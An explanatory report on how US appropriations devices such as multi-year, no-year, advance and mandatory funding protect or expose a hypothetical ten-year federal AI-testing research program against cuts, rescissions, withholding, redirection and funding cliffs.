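# Multi-year, no-year and mandatory appropriations as protection for long research programs

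## How does federal money reach a research program, and where can it be lost?

The United States government pays for research mainly through appropriations, which are laws that let an agency commit and spend money for a stated purpose. Most appropriations cover a single fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30, and then Congress votes again. Research often takes much longer. Congress can also keep funds available for several years or indefinitely, enact them a year or more ahead, or provide them under a standing law that needs no yearly vote. Each arrangement changes only some steps of the ordinary budget process, and whether it could fund, for example, ten years of work preparing for more capable AI systems depends on which steps it changes.

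The Constitution requires an appropriation before money can leave the Treasury, but voting on appropriations every year is only a custom. In *The Appropriations Process*, Saturno and Lynch (2022) trace single-year funding back to the First Congress.

### Discretionary and mandatory spending

Congress controls discretionary spending through appropriations acts and decides most of it each year. Mandatory spending comes from other laws and continues without a yearly vote for as long as those laws provide. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts federal spending in fiscal year 2025 at about $7.0 trillion, of which $4.2 trillion was mandatory, $1.9 trillion was discretionary and the rest was interest on the debt.

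Most mandatory money goes to benefits for people who qualify under rules set in law, mainly Social Security and Medicare, but some goes to other purposes. In their breakdown of the 2025 figures, Ready, Salazar and Verboon (2026) list the CHIPS Act, the 2022 semiconductor law, among the "other programs" that together cost $177 billion.

Most federal research funding is discretionary. Congress typically provides it through 9 of the 12 regular appropriations bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025), so no single vote settles the research budget. The 2026 update of that report estimates the total for fiscal year 2025 at $192.2 billion.

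### One dollar, from statute to payment

Suppose Congress wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, to spend ten years developing ways to test AI systems. This hypothetical program illustrates the actual steps by which federal money reaches research.

The first step is authorization, a law that creates a program or sets the sums Congress may later provide, but it does not itself provide money. Congress could authorize $100 million a year for the testing program for ten years and then provide nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (2020) explains that House and Senate rules treat the authorized sum as a ceiling on later appropriations, not a minimum. Congress can also fund a program whose authorization has lapsed. The rule against this is a rule of debate, so money enacted in breach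 of it can generally still be spent.

Work on the president's budget starts about eighteen months before the fiscal year begins. NIST would send its request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which revises it. The president is supposed to send Congress a combined budget by the first Monday in February, but this is only a proposal. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then each draft 12 spending bills, one per subcommittee. NIST's regular money comes from three accounts in the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). The testing work would fit most naturally in the account for laboratory programs.

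An account is usually a single paragraph of the act that provides a lump sum, and it might not mention the testing program. The committees more often state the amount they intend for each activity in the report that accompanies the bill. Saturno and Lynch note that agencies tend to follow these reports, but a report is not legally binding unless the act incorporates it.

Once the president signs, NIST has budget authority, the legal power to make commitments that the Treasury will pay. At this stage, a research program holds, and can lose, this authority rather than cash. The Government Accountability Office (2004) explains in *Availability of Appropriations* that the government does not set money aside for appropriations but pays its bills out of revenue and borrowing as they come in.

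NIST cannot use the whole permission to spend at once, because OMB first apportions it, or releases it in installments. The practice grew out of nineteenth-century abuses, when agencies spent all their money before the year ended and left Congress little choice but to give them more. The Antideficiency Act, a set of provisions dating from 1870, now forbids an agency to commit more than Congress has appropriated or OMB has apportioned.

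The agency then obligates the money, which means making a binding commitment to spend it, as when NIST signs a grant with a university. The university draws the money as needed, perhaps over several years, and each payment is an outlay. Congress controls the obligations that agencies may make but mostly doesn't control the timing of outlays. Laboratories can therefore keep spending old grants for some time after Congress has cut the program that awarded them.

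### Stopgaps and shutdowns

Congress often doesn't finish the 12 bills by October 1. It then passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that usually funds agencies at about the previous year's rate. These resolutions commonly forbid "new starts", meaning activities that had no money the year before, but list exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies.

Fiscal year 2027 began under a continuing resolution lasting until December 11, 2026. A month before the year began, Congress had cleared none of the 12 appropriations bills, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. The bills were still unfinished at the end of November. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, described another stopgap as the most likely outcome, with the administration reportedly suggesting an end date of March 31.

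A stopgap resolution can protect a program that already exists. The president requested $18.8 billion for NASA in fiscal year 2027, but the resolution holds the agency at its 2026 level of $24.4 billion. A program due to begin in October 2026 is much worse off. Unless Congress makes an exception, a ban on new starts that lasts until March 31 delays the program for half the fiscal year, leaving the agency six months to invite proposals, review them and sign grants before one-year money expires.

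If a continuing resolution expires and nothing replaces it, the Antideficiency Act forces a shutdown. Agencies still follow two opinions that Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti issued in 1980 and 1981, which require agencies without appropriations to stop work and send staff home, except for activities such as protecting life and property. The 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days, longer than any before it. Two partial shutdowns followed in 2026. The first began in January and ended on February 3. The second affected only the Department of Homeland Security and lasted 76 days, from February 14 to April 30. Grants that an agency signed before a lapse remain valid commitments, but the staff who manage them may be furloughed.

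### How long the money stays usable

Every appropriation has a period of availability, during which the agency may make new obligations from it. This period is one fiscal year unless the act expressly provides otherwise. Congress can set a longer period, typically five years for military construction, or remove the limit with the phrase "to remain available until expended". Time limits are one of Congress's main tools of control, because an agency whose money expires has to return to Congress and justify its request for more.

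Once an appropriation expires, the agency may not take on new obligations, such as new grants. For five more fiscal years it may use the expired account to pay bills on grants and contracts it signed in time, to record obligations it had failed to record, and to correct amounts it had set too low. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for appropriation accounts available for definite periods*, the account then closes and the Treasury cancels whatever is left, including sums the agency has committed but not yet paid. The agency pays any later bills from its current appropriation for the same purpose, up to 1 percent of that appropriation. One-year money for fiscal year 2027, for example, expires on September 30, 2027, and its account closes on September 30, 2032.

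Within those limits, a one-year appropriation can pay for research lasting several years. In 1985 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, held that the National Institutes of Health had to pay for each year of a research grant out of that year's appropriation. It dropped the reasoning behind that decision in a 1988 case about small-business centers. In 2002 it held that the Department of Education could fund a five-year grant entirely from one year's money, because the agency's need is to make the grant, which it does on the day of the award. The wording of a particular appropriation can still rule this out.

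Cost and the account's closing date make it hard for NIST to sign ten-year grants in the first year. At $1 million per project per year, $100 million covers a hundred projects for one year but only ten for ten years. Even a grant signed on the first day of fiscal year 2027 has at most six years before its account closes, so the last four years would have no dependable source of payment unless Congress exempted the account by law. *Availability of Appropriations* advises agencies whose programs need longer to consider asking for such an exemption.

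### Five ways to lose the money

A program can lose funding at any of these steps, and the losses differ in who causes them and in which money they hit.

1. Congress votes less next year. Say the testing program receives $100 million in its third year and $60 million in its fourth, and has to close two of its five laboratories. The threat is a familiar one at the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), Congress gave it $9.1 billion for fiscal year 2025, and the administration then asked for $3.9 billion for 2026. For 2027 the administration proposed a 55 percent cut. The House bill that ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts* describes rejects the deepest reductions to the science agencies but still contains significant ones.

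2. Congress rescinds money already enacted. In March, with $40 million of the year's $100 million committed to grants, a new act cancels the other $60 million. Congress may cancel the uncommitted balance of a time-limited appropriation at any point until the account closes, and it can cancel funds with no expiry date too. Nor is this an emergency power: rescissions appear regularly in ordinary appropriations bills.

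3. The executive withholds it. Imagine that OMB releases nothing to the testing program until the last week of September, and most of the year's money expires before NIST can sign a grant. The general name for such withholding or delay is impoundment, and a 1974 statute, the Impoundment Control Act, restricts it.

4. The executive redirects it. NIST spends its full $100 million, but half goes to a semiconductor project that the same account happens to cover. Moving money within an account, known as reprogramming, generally needs no new law, though the agency must often notify the committees. Moving it between accounts does need authority in law. Redirection can also work through the choice of recipients. In May 2026 OMB proposed a rule that would substantially change how agencies award grants, and critics argue that politics would displace merit. The current continuing resolution blocks the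 rule, but only for as long as the resolution lasts.

5. The funding law reaches its end date. A law provides $100 million a year through fiscal year 2031, and on October 1, 2031, the program has staff, leases and no income. Budget writers call this a funding cliff. Mandatory programs are exposed to it as well, since some of them, including the Children's Health Insurance Program, need periodic renewal. The date to watch is the one in the law that provides the money; an authorization can lapse while appropriations continue. A shutdown is a small case of the same loss, with a stopgap as the law that ends.

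### Why ten years meets all five

A ten-year program funded by ordinary annual appropriations needs ten of them, from at least five Congresses, and spans two or three presidential elections. OMB apportions the program's money every year, and any balance not yet committed can be rescinded. A description of AI testing that Congress wrote in the first year may fit the field badly by the eighth. Managers will need flexibility to move money around, but that flexibility also makes it possible to redirect money away from the program's purpose. Any law that funds the program for less than the full decade must be renewed partway through.

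Modest yearly risks add up over that span. If the chance of a serious loss from any of the five causes were one in ten each year, and the years were independent, the program would have about a 35 percent chance of avoiding a serious loss for ten years (0.9 to the tenth power). The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, and real years are not independent, because a hostile Congress or president stays in office for several of them. This clustering might raise the chance of a decade without a serious loss, but it also makes the bad periods longer, and a laboratory that can survive one year of low funding may close if it lasts for four.

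Reducing one of the five risks can increase another. Suppose Congress gave the testing program its whole $1 billion in the first year, with no expiry date. The program would no longer depend on nine further votes, but it would begin with a large uncommitted balance. For most of the decade, a later Congress could cancel what remained of that balance, or a later president could try to withhold it.

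## What do multi-year, no-year, advance and mandatory funds each change?

Congress can protect a program's money by giving the agency longer to commit it, enacting funding for future years ahead of time, or removing the need for a yearly vote. A program can have one of these protections without the others, though discussions of "long-term funding" often conflate them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding* gives examples of both kinds of mismatch. In its fiscal year 2019 act, Congress gave the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supports local public radio and television stations, $445 million for fiscal year 2021. The corporation had money two years ahead, but Congress still voted on its funding every year. In fiscal year 2012, Congress provided $14.9 billion with no expiry date for rental vouchers. The housing department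 could commit that sum at any time, but the program still needed a new appropriation for the following year.

The *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023*, which suspended the federal debt limit, provided $24.5 billion to a veterans' fund for care and research related to toxic exposures. The money was advance funding, because it became available in October 2024; multi-year, because it stays open to new commitments until September 2029; and mandatory, because no appropriations act had to release it.

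### The wording that creates each device

Multi-year funds are available for a fixed period of more than one year. When Congress funded veterans' hospitals for fiscal year 2020, it let $250 million of the money for buildings "remain available until September 30, 2021", which gave the Department of Veterans Affairs two years to commit it.

No-year funds, which usually "remain available until expended", are not subject to the five-year closing rule, so an agency can use them to pay for a ten-year grant. They also remain available if Congress later refuses to add to them. Congress once gave the Federal Aviation Administration no-year money to buy aircraft and refused a request for more the next year. The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), held that the agency could keep using the earlier money, according to *Availability of Appropriations*. A later Congress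 can still restrict an old balance without canceling it. In a 1951 case, Congress had put a yearly ceiling on some of a planning commission's costs, and GAO concluded that the commission could not use older no-year money to exceed it.

Longer availability matters a great deal for continuing services, such as running a laboratory, because an agency must generally buy them with money from the period when the contractor does the work. In the last week of fiscal year 2008, the National Cancer Institute used that year's money to buy $326 million of services at its Frederick research center for the following year. GAO agreed with the department in *Department of Health and Human Services* (2013) that this broke the law. Money available for two years would have avoided the problem.

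A multi-year contract is different from multi-year funds. A 1994 statute lets agencies sign contracts for up to five years while committing only the first year's cost and the estimated cost of canceling. Every year after the first still depends on later appropriations.

An advance appropriation first becomes available in a fiscal year after the one the act covers. For example, an act for fiscal year 2019 provides a sum that "shall become available on October 1, 2019", the first day of fiscal year 2020. Congress first used advance appropriations in 1962, for airport construction grants. It usually makes them one year ahead and occasionally two. The start date does not determine how long the money lasts, so an advance appropriation can be one-year, multi-year or no-year money. For foster care, Congress has made advance appropriations for only the first quarter of the following year.

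Two similar-sounding devices, forward funding and advance funding, shift the timing of money by only months, so neither would do much for a ten-year research program. Forward funding becomes available late in the current fiscal year, usually on July 1, and carries over into the next one. Congress uses it for education and job-training programs that have to sign commitments in the summer before classes begin. Advance funding lets an agency spend extra money in the last weeks of a fiscal year and charge it to the next year's appropriation. As of 2019, only two accounts had it, both for worker benefits whose total cost is hard to predict.

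A cap-exempt account is discretionary money that Congress leaves out of a legal limit on total discretionary spending. In the Fiscal Responsibility Act, for example, Congress allowed $604 million for policing health care fraud in fiscal year 2024 on top of that year's cap. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave some medical research a similar exemption. The exemption makes the money easier to fit into the budget, but Congress still has to appropriate it each year.

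A time-limited mandatory account provides certain sums for certain years through a law other than an appropriations act. In that law, Congress writes that "there are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated" the sums for each year. The words "are appropriated" provide the money, whereas a law with the wording "are authorized to be appropriated" is only an authorization.

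### One billion dollars a year for ten years

Suppose a research program needs $1 billion a year for a decade, and Congress passes one law to fund it and no later law that affects it. The agency commits $1 billion each year for as long as it can. The table shows the uncommitted money the agency could still use under that law.

| Funding law | Day one | Start of year two | Start of year six |
|---|---|---|---|
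| Annual appropriation of $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| No-year lump sum of $10 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion | $5 billion |
| Ten-year advance appropriation | $1 billion now, $9 billion in later years | $1 billion now, $8 billion in later years | $1 billion now, $4 billion in later years |
| Cap-exempt authorization of $1 billion a year | Nothing until Congress appropriates | Nothing | Nothing |
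| Ten-year mandatory account | $1 billion now, $9 billion in later years | $1 billion now, $8 billion in later years | $1 billion now, $4 billion in later years |

With annual money, the program reaches year six only if Congress has voted to fund it six times. The cap-exempt authorization needs the same yearly votes, including one before the program can begin. If a fiscal year starts before Congress has passed either an appropriation or a stopgap, programs with either of these kinds of funding have to stop making new commitments, while programs with the other three kinds can continue.

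With the lump sum, the agency could sign ten-year grants for the full $10 billion on day one, provided OMB had approved its use. This would protect the money from rescission, which normally reaches only uncommitted balances, but it would also fix the research plan for a decade. The agency can't do this with the ten-year advance appropriation, because it may not commit year-six money until year six begins. The later installments therefore stay uncommitted, and Congress can cut them. In fiscal year 2012, for example, Congress canceled $650 million of the $4 billion advance it had enacted the year before for rental vouchers.

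At the start, the mandatory account gives the program the same legal position as the ten-year advance. The two differ in the rules Congress has to satisfy to create them and in which committees write them. Both fix the amount in dollars, so at 2 percent inflation, the tenth year's $1 billion would buy only what about $840 million buys in the first year. The program would need a new law to make up the difference.

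### When the cost counts

The budgetary cost of each type of funding depends largely on the year in which scorekeepers count it. The scorekeepers, who are the Congressional Budget Office and the two budget committees, estimate what a bill costs so that Congress can compare the cost with the limits it has set. They count new budget authority in the first year that an agency may commit it, however long it remains available.

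Annual funding for the example therefore costs $1 billion each year, while the lump sum costs $10 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. The House budget plan for fiscal year 2027, in the House Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Print 119–37* (2026), allows $42.4 billion of new budget authority for general science, space and technology, and a $10 billion lump sum would take up nearly a quarter of it. Appropriators would have to cut other programs deeply for a year or find a way to keep the sum from counting against the total. No-year money also weakens Congress's yearly control, and GAO holds that Congress should provide it only for compelling reasons.

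The advance appropriation counts as $1 billion in each of the ten years, so the nine later installments don't count toward the total for the year Congress votes for them. Appropriators in each later year have $1 billion less to distribute.

Congress capped discretionary spending by law at $1.59 trillion for fiscal year 2024 and about $1.61 trillion for 2025. Spending above a cap would have triggered across-the-board cuts, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Discretionary Spending Caps in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* (2023). There are no such caps for fiscal year 2027. Congress now sets the total through a budget resolution, a spending plan that both chambers adopt and the president doesn't sign. The resolution gives the Appropriations Committees a sum to divide, called an allocation. If the chambers don't agree on a resolution, each can set its own allocation through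 what the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch* calls a deeming resolution.

Members enforce these allocations by raising a point of order, an objection that a bill breaks the chamber's rules. The House can generally waive one by simple majority, while the Senate usually needs 60 votes. The Fiscal Responsibility Act also sets a total of $1.638 trillion for fiscal year 2027, but it applies only to allocations, and no automatic cuts enforce it. The House Appropriations Committee's 12 bills already exceed that total, at $1.925 trillion before offsets, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *House FY 2027 Appropriations Would Increase Spending Topline by $162 Billion*.

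Now that the caps have ended, a cap exemption helps a program only if Congress also exempts the money from the Appropriations Committees' allocations, or if caps return during the decade.

House rules add a smaller obstacle for no-year and advance money. An appropriation that lasts beyond the fiscal year is generally open to a point of order unless existing law permits it. A program's supporters can avoid this by getting the longer period written into the authorization beforehand.

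### Limits on advance appropriations

An advance appropriation lets Congress approve spending in one year's act and count it against a later year's budget. In its fiscal year 2019 act, Congress provided $16.5 billion to help schools teach disadvantaged children in the next academic year. Of that, $10.8 billion became available in October 2019 and so counted against fiscal year 2020.

Some observers worried that growing use of advance appropriations would tie up future budgets. Congress limited them to $23.5 billion in its budget resolution for fiscal year 2001 and has renewed the limit in various forms since. By 2021 the limit was $28.852 billion. The Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order* (2021) lists separate exceptions for public broadcasting, veterans' medical care, Indian health and the infrastructure bill then before Congress.

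In the Fiscal Responsibility Act, Congress kept the $28.852 billion limit on total advance appropriations. In the Senate, only accounts on an approved list could receive these advances, and only for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Exceeding these limits required 60 votes. A ten-year advance of $1 billion a year would have broken the rule despite being well under the dollar limit, because most of its installments would have fallen after 2026.

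Both chambers' limits appear to have lapsed. The House limit covered only bills for fiscal year 2024, and the Senate limit covered only bills for 2024 and 2025. The Senate limit was also due to end once both chambers adopted a budget resolution for either year, which they did on April 10, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's account of that resolution, *H.Con.Res. 14* (2025), mentions no new limit, and neither does its account of the next one, *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026). The Senate Budget Committee's current *Budget Points of Order* still lists the old rule, but the rule's exceptions stop at 2026.

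A ten-year advance appropriation may therefore face no special dollar ceiling today, though each installment would still count against its own year's allocation. Congress could restore the ceiling in any budget resolution. The House passed a budget resolution for fiscal year 2027 in July 2026 (House Republican Conference, *Chairwoman McClain, Chairman Arrington Applaud House Passage of FY27 Budget Resolution*, 2026). The text that went to the Rules Committee has no section on advance appropriations.

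### Offsets for mandatory money

A mandatory account does not compete for room in the yearly appropriations bills, but Congress has rules against adding its cost to the deficit. The Senate's pay-as-you-go rule applies over both five and ten years. The $10 billion account would need $10 billion in spending cuts or new revenue over the decade, roughly half of it in the first five years, unless 60 senators voted to waive the rule. The House's stricter cut-as-you-go rule allows only cuts in other mandatory spending as offsets, but a simple majority can set it aside.

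Other rules push Congress to give such accounts an end date. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 5* (2025), which sets the chamber's rules for 2025 and 2026, members can object to a committee's bill if it raises mandatory spending by more than $2.5 billion in any of the four decades after the first. The Senate has a similar rule for deficit increases above $5 billion. A permanent account of $1 billion a year costs $10 billion in each later decade, which exceeds both limits. An account that stops after year ten stays within them if most of its money has been paid out by then. The end date makes the account easier to enact, but the program faces a sharp drop in funding when the account expires.

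Reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by simple majority, can get around the offset rules. Congress decides in a budget resolution which committees may write such a bill and how much they may add to the deficit. In the fiscal year 2025 resolution, it allowed the Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee to add up to $20 billion over ten years, and the example account would have used half of that. In the fiscal year 2026 resolution, Congress instructed only the committees responsible for homeland security and the judiciary, so that resolution provided no way to fund a science account.

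Congress can also override the normal scoring rules. In the Fiscal Responsibility Act, it provided $22 billion of no-year money for a Commerce Department fund. The money would normally have counted as mandatory because it was not in an appropriations act, but Congress directed scorekeepers to treat it as discretionary and leave it off the pay-as-you-go tally.

The offset rules let appropriators cut an existing mandatory account in a yearly bill and use the savings to make room for other programs. They can also cancel unused no-year balances for the same purpose, and the House's 2027 bills do both. A large sum that the agency has been slow to commit is therefore tempting to cut, even for members who have nothing against the program.

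### The emergency designation

Congress can avoid most of these limits by designating money as emergency spending. The fiscal year 2026 budget resolution restored this option in the House, where discretionary money designated this way no longer counts toward any budget limit. The resolution took effect on April 29, 2026, when the House adopted it 215 to 211 (RegFollower, *US House passes FY 2026 budget resolution*, 2026). In the Senate, any member can challenge an emergency designation, and keeping it then takes 60 votes.

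Congress has already stretched the term "emergency" to cover funding planned years ahead, as it would have to for a ten-year research plan. In the infrastructure law of 2021 and a gun safety law of 2022, it enacted advance appropriations running through fiscal year 2026 and designated them as emergency money.

The drawback of emergency money is that it is outside the regular allocation, so when it stops, appropriators have to find room for the program among everything else they fund. The National Taxpayers Union counts $66 billion in advance appropriations from those two laws that the House's 2027 bills don't extend.

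### Which device prevents which loss

The table below shows how each type of funding protects a program against the five ways to lose money. "Protected" means the program keeps the money without a new vote, though Congress can still change the law. No type of funding by itself prevents redirection, which depends mostly on how narrowly Congress describes the purpose of the money.

| Device | Congress votes less next year | Congress rescinds | The executive withholds | The executive redirects | The funding law ends |
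|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Exposed every year | Exposed, up to one year's money | Exposed; uncommitted money expires on September 30 | Depends on the wording | Every year |
| Multi-year funds | Protected for sums already enacted | Exposed until committed | Exposed, but a delay takes longer to make the money expire | Depends on the wording | When the period closes |
| No-year lump sum | Protected until the sum runs out | Exposed, with the largest balance at the start | Exposed to delay, but the money does not expire | Depends on the wording; the most money is at stake at once | No end date, but the money runs out |
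| Ten-year advance appropriation | Protected | Exposed; future installments stay uncommitted | Exposed each year; one-year installments can expire | Depends on the wording | After year ten |
| Forward or advance funding | Exposed, with a few months' relief at most | Exposed until committed | Exposed | Depends on the wording | Within about two years |
| Cap-exempt authorization | Exposed, though a cut frees no room under a cap | Exposed once Congress appropriates | Same as annual money, unless Congress gives it longer | Depends on the wording | When the exemption or the yearly money ends |
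| Ten-year mandatory account | Protected | Exposed, and savings can pay for other programs | Exposed if the agency chooses when and to whom to award grants | Depends on the wording | After year ten |

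## Why would a device hold if any later Congress can repeal it?

A ten-year appropriation is an ordinary law, which Congress can repeal or amend at any time. If it protects a research program, that is because repealing it takes votes the program's opponents may not have.

### One Congress cannot bind the next

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that Parliament could not limit the power of later Parliaments. He quoted Cicero's remark that whoever repeals a law also repeals any clause in it that forbids repeal (Sanders 2021, *State Con Law Case of the Week*). American courts apply the same rule. Ohio's legislature had "permanently established" a county seat in Canfield, but in 1879 the Supreme Court held that this did not bind later legislatures.

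Congress can't even dictate the wording of a future repeal. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a law cannot require later Congresses to make exceptions to it "expressly". A clause allowing cuts to a research account only by acts that name the account would therefore give it no legal protection.

The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that courts should drop the rule. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the voting requirement. A simple majority could not remove the requirement first and then lift the ban, which answers Cicero. They argue that such laws would let governments make credible promises. For example, lenders might charge less interest if a future government needed a supermajority to repudiate its debts.

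They also argue that Congress already constrains its successors in ways nobody objects to. It can give a law an end date, so a later Congress must act to keep it. A legislature could also replace the park's smooth paths with gravel, so that a later majority that favors bicycles would have to pay for repaving.

Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that the original meaning of the Constitution forbids entrenchment, and that allowing it would in effect let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote. They think entrenchment is generally desirable only if a law passes by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce entrenched laws, and warns that interest groups would use them to lock in favors.

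Congress still may not forbid its successors to repeal funding for a research program, but it may leave them with a situation that is hard to undo. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment and question whether there is a good reason to restrict only formal entrenchment, in which the law itself bars repeal.

Signed research contracts offer some protection because the government may owe damages if a later Congress breaks them. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court discussed the rule against binding later legislatures but still held the government liable for breaking its contracts with several financial institutions. The damages for a research contract might be small, though, because federal contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience.

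### The two-year limit on army money

The Constitution sets a time limit on only one kind of appropriation, money to "raise and support Armies," which may not last longer than two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2*, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina had proposed a limit of one year, following Parliament's practice of funding the British army annually. Alexander Hamilton argued that the clause would bind even a future Congress that wanted to give the president permanent army funding.

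The executive branch reads the limit narrowly. In 1904 the Solicitor General concluded that it did not cover the cost of arming and equipping an army, and in 1948 the Attorney General applied that reasoning to aircraft. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this reading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024). The 2025 reconciliation law provided $156 billion in military money lasting four years. Just Security's *The Constitution’s Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* argues that this is unconstitutional, and objects that even a House majority opposed to the operations the money pays for could not end them by refusing to appropriate. Supporters of long research programs want their own funding to be protected from a later House majority in the same way.

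Civilian research faces no such limit. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd.* (2024) concerned an agency that draws its money from the Federal Reserve's earnings every year, up to a cap, without a vote in Congress. Lenders argued that each chamber must be able to cut off an agency's funding by doing nothing. Seven of the nine justices disagreed, holding that an appropriation needs only a law that identifies the money's source and purpose. They pointed out that the First Congress had given the Customs Service and the Post Office funding with no time limit.

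The ruling protected the bureau's funding from the lenders' challenge, but Congress could still cut it. The following year, Congress lowered the cap on that funding from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 percent.

### What happens when Congress does nothing

As in the lenders' argument, the main advantage of longer funding is that money already enacted for future years continues unless the House, the Senate and the president agree to cancel it. Annual funding needs their agreement every year to continue.

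Appropriating many years of money at once changes who can end a program. A majority of either chamber can block an annual appropriation, and so can 41 senators, because ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes. A president can also veto it, and 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to prevent an override. Once Congress has enacted ten years of money, canceling it normally requires a new law, so none of these groups can cancel it alone and most of them can block an attempt to do so.

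Posner and Vermeule see the ordinary rule, that laws continue until repealed, as a compromise between stability and flexibility. Annual appropriations give Congress more flexibility than that rule does, and a ten-year appropriation moves a program back toward it.

Annual funding differs less from these devices in practice than in law. Few members will block a whole spending bill to stop one research program, and stopgap resolutions usually keep existing programs going. Annual funding is therefore more likely to shrink in a negotiated bill than to stop because Congress failed to act.

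The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026, now before Congress, would narrow the gap further by automatically continuing existing programs for successive 14-day periods when their appropriations lapse. Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell (2026) argue in *Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot* that the two-year clause forbids this for the army but that it would be constitutional for civilian programs. An annually funded research program would then survive a deadlock, but Congress could still reduce its funding in the next regular bill.

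### The votes needed to cancel money

Congress has four main ways to cancel money it has already provided. All four require a majority in the House and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. They differ in how many Senate votes they need and which money they can cancel.

| Route | Votes needed in the Senate | Money it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 60 to end debate, then a majority | Any uncommitted money |
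| Rescission bill under the 1974 Impoundment Control Act | A majority | Uncommitted money that the president has asked Congress to cancel |
| Reconciliation | A majority | Mandatory money overseen by committees that the budget resolution instructs |
| Rider in an appropriations act | 60 to end debate on the whole bill, then a majority | Any uncommitted money, including mandatory money |

An ordinary repeal is the hardest way to undo such a device, because even a party that controls both chambers and the presidency usually needs some votes from the other party in the Senate.

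A rescission bill avoids that hurdle because the 1974 act limits debate on it. The president must first send Congress a list of proposed cancellations. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that the president may propose cancellations for policy reasons and withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers them. The bill loses its special treatment after those 45 days, and it can cancel only what the president has listed. Congress used this route in 2025 to cancel public broadcasting's advance appropriations.

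A rescission bill can cancel some mandatory money. The president's 2018 rescission request included unused mandatory funds for children's health insurance. The House passed the bill, but the Senate voted 50 to 48 against taking it up, even though the president's party controlled both chambers. A simple majority can be hard to assemble when the money helps people in many states.

Reconciliation applies to laws on revenue and mandatory spending, so it generally can't reach a no-year or advance appropriation that Congress made in a regular spending bill. It is a greater threat to a mandatory research account, but only if the budget resolution instructs the committee responsible for that account. The fiscal year 2026 resolution didn't instruct the science committees, but a later one could.

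Riders, which are provisions that appropriators attach to spending bills, need 60 votes in the Senate, but senators cast those votes on the whole bill. To keep the government open, a senator may vote for a bill that cuts a research program they support. The Congressional Research Service traces House rules allowing such cuts to 1876, when the House barred appropriations bills from changing existing law except through germane provisions that reduced spending.

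The routes for cancelling the money differ by funding device. Congress can rescind a no-year lump sum or a ten-year advance appropriation without 60 Senate votes only if the president requests it. It can cut a mandatory account through reconciliation without a presidential request, but this requires a budget resolution and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the president's signature. Under divided government, both routes are difficult, and the main danger is a cut that the parties agree to as part of a larger deal. When one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, it can cancel either kind of funding without any votes from the other party.

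The 60-vote hurdle is only a Senate rule. Senate rules require 67 votes to end debate on changing them, but FindLaw's *Can the Senate Bind Itself So That Only a Supermajority Can Change* reports that most constitutional analysts think each new Senate may set its own procedures by majority vote. A ten-year research plan protected by this hurdle depends on five successive Congresses keeping it.

### What the default is worth over ten years

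Suppose a program funded annually faces a hypothetical 10 percent risk of a crippling cut each year. It then has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years without one. If longer-term funding lowers the yearly risk to 2 percent, the chance rises to 82 percent (0.98 to the tenth power).

That calculation assumes the same risk of repeal every year, but hostile majorities tend to arrive after elections. If the only danger came from two changes of party control, each with a 30 percent risk of repeal, the program would have a 49 percent chance of surviving (0.7 times 0.7).

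The next table combines the two kinds of risk, applying the 30 percent risk to each year when control changes and the ordinary risk to all other years.

| Changes of party control in ten years | Survival with 10% risk in other years | Survival with 2% risk in other years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 82% |
| Two | 21% | 42% |
| Three | 16% | 30% |

Longer funding roughly doubles the chance of survival in every row, but after two changes of control the program is still more likely to fail than to last. Three changes in ten years is realistic, since control of the House, the Senate and the presidency passed to a single party in 2017, 2021 and 2025. The table is too pessimistic for a program that both parties like, because a new majority would have little reason to repeal it. The 82 percent figure may be closer for such a program, and winning support from both parties could protect it more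 than a stronger legal device would.

### How long programs actually last

Research on program survival contradicts the claim, made by many people in Washington, that government programs never die. In a conversation published by the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cites work by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of dying or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. If those yearly chances are independent, between 60 and 66 percent of programs would survive the decade intact.

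In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell followed the funding of every federal domestic program that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They compared the party makeup of the Congress that created each program with that of later Congresses. Changes in party makeup strongly affected whether programs survived and how much money they received.

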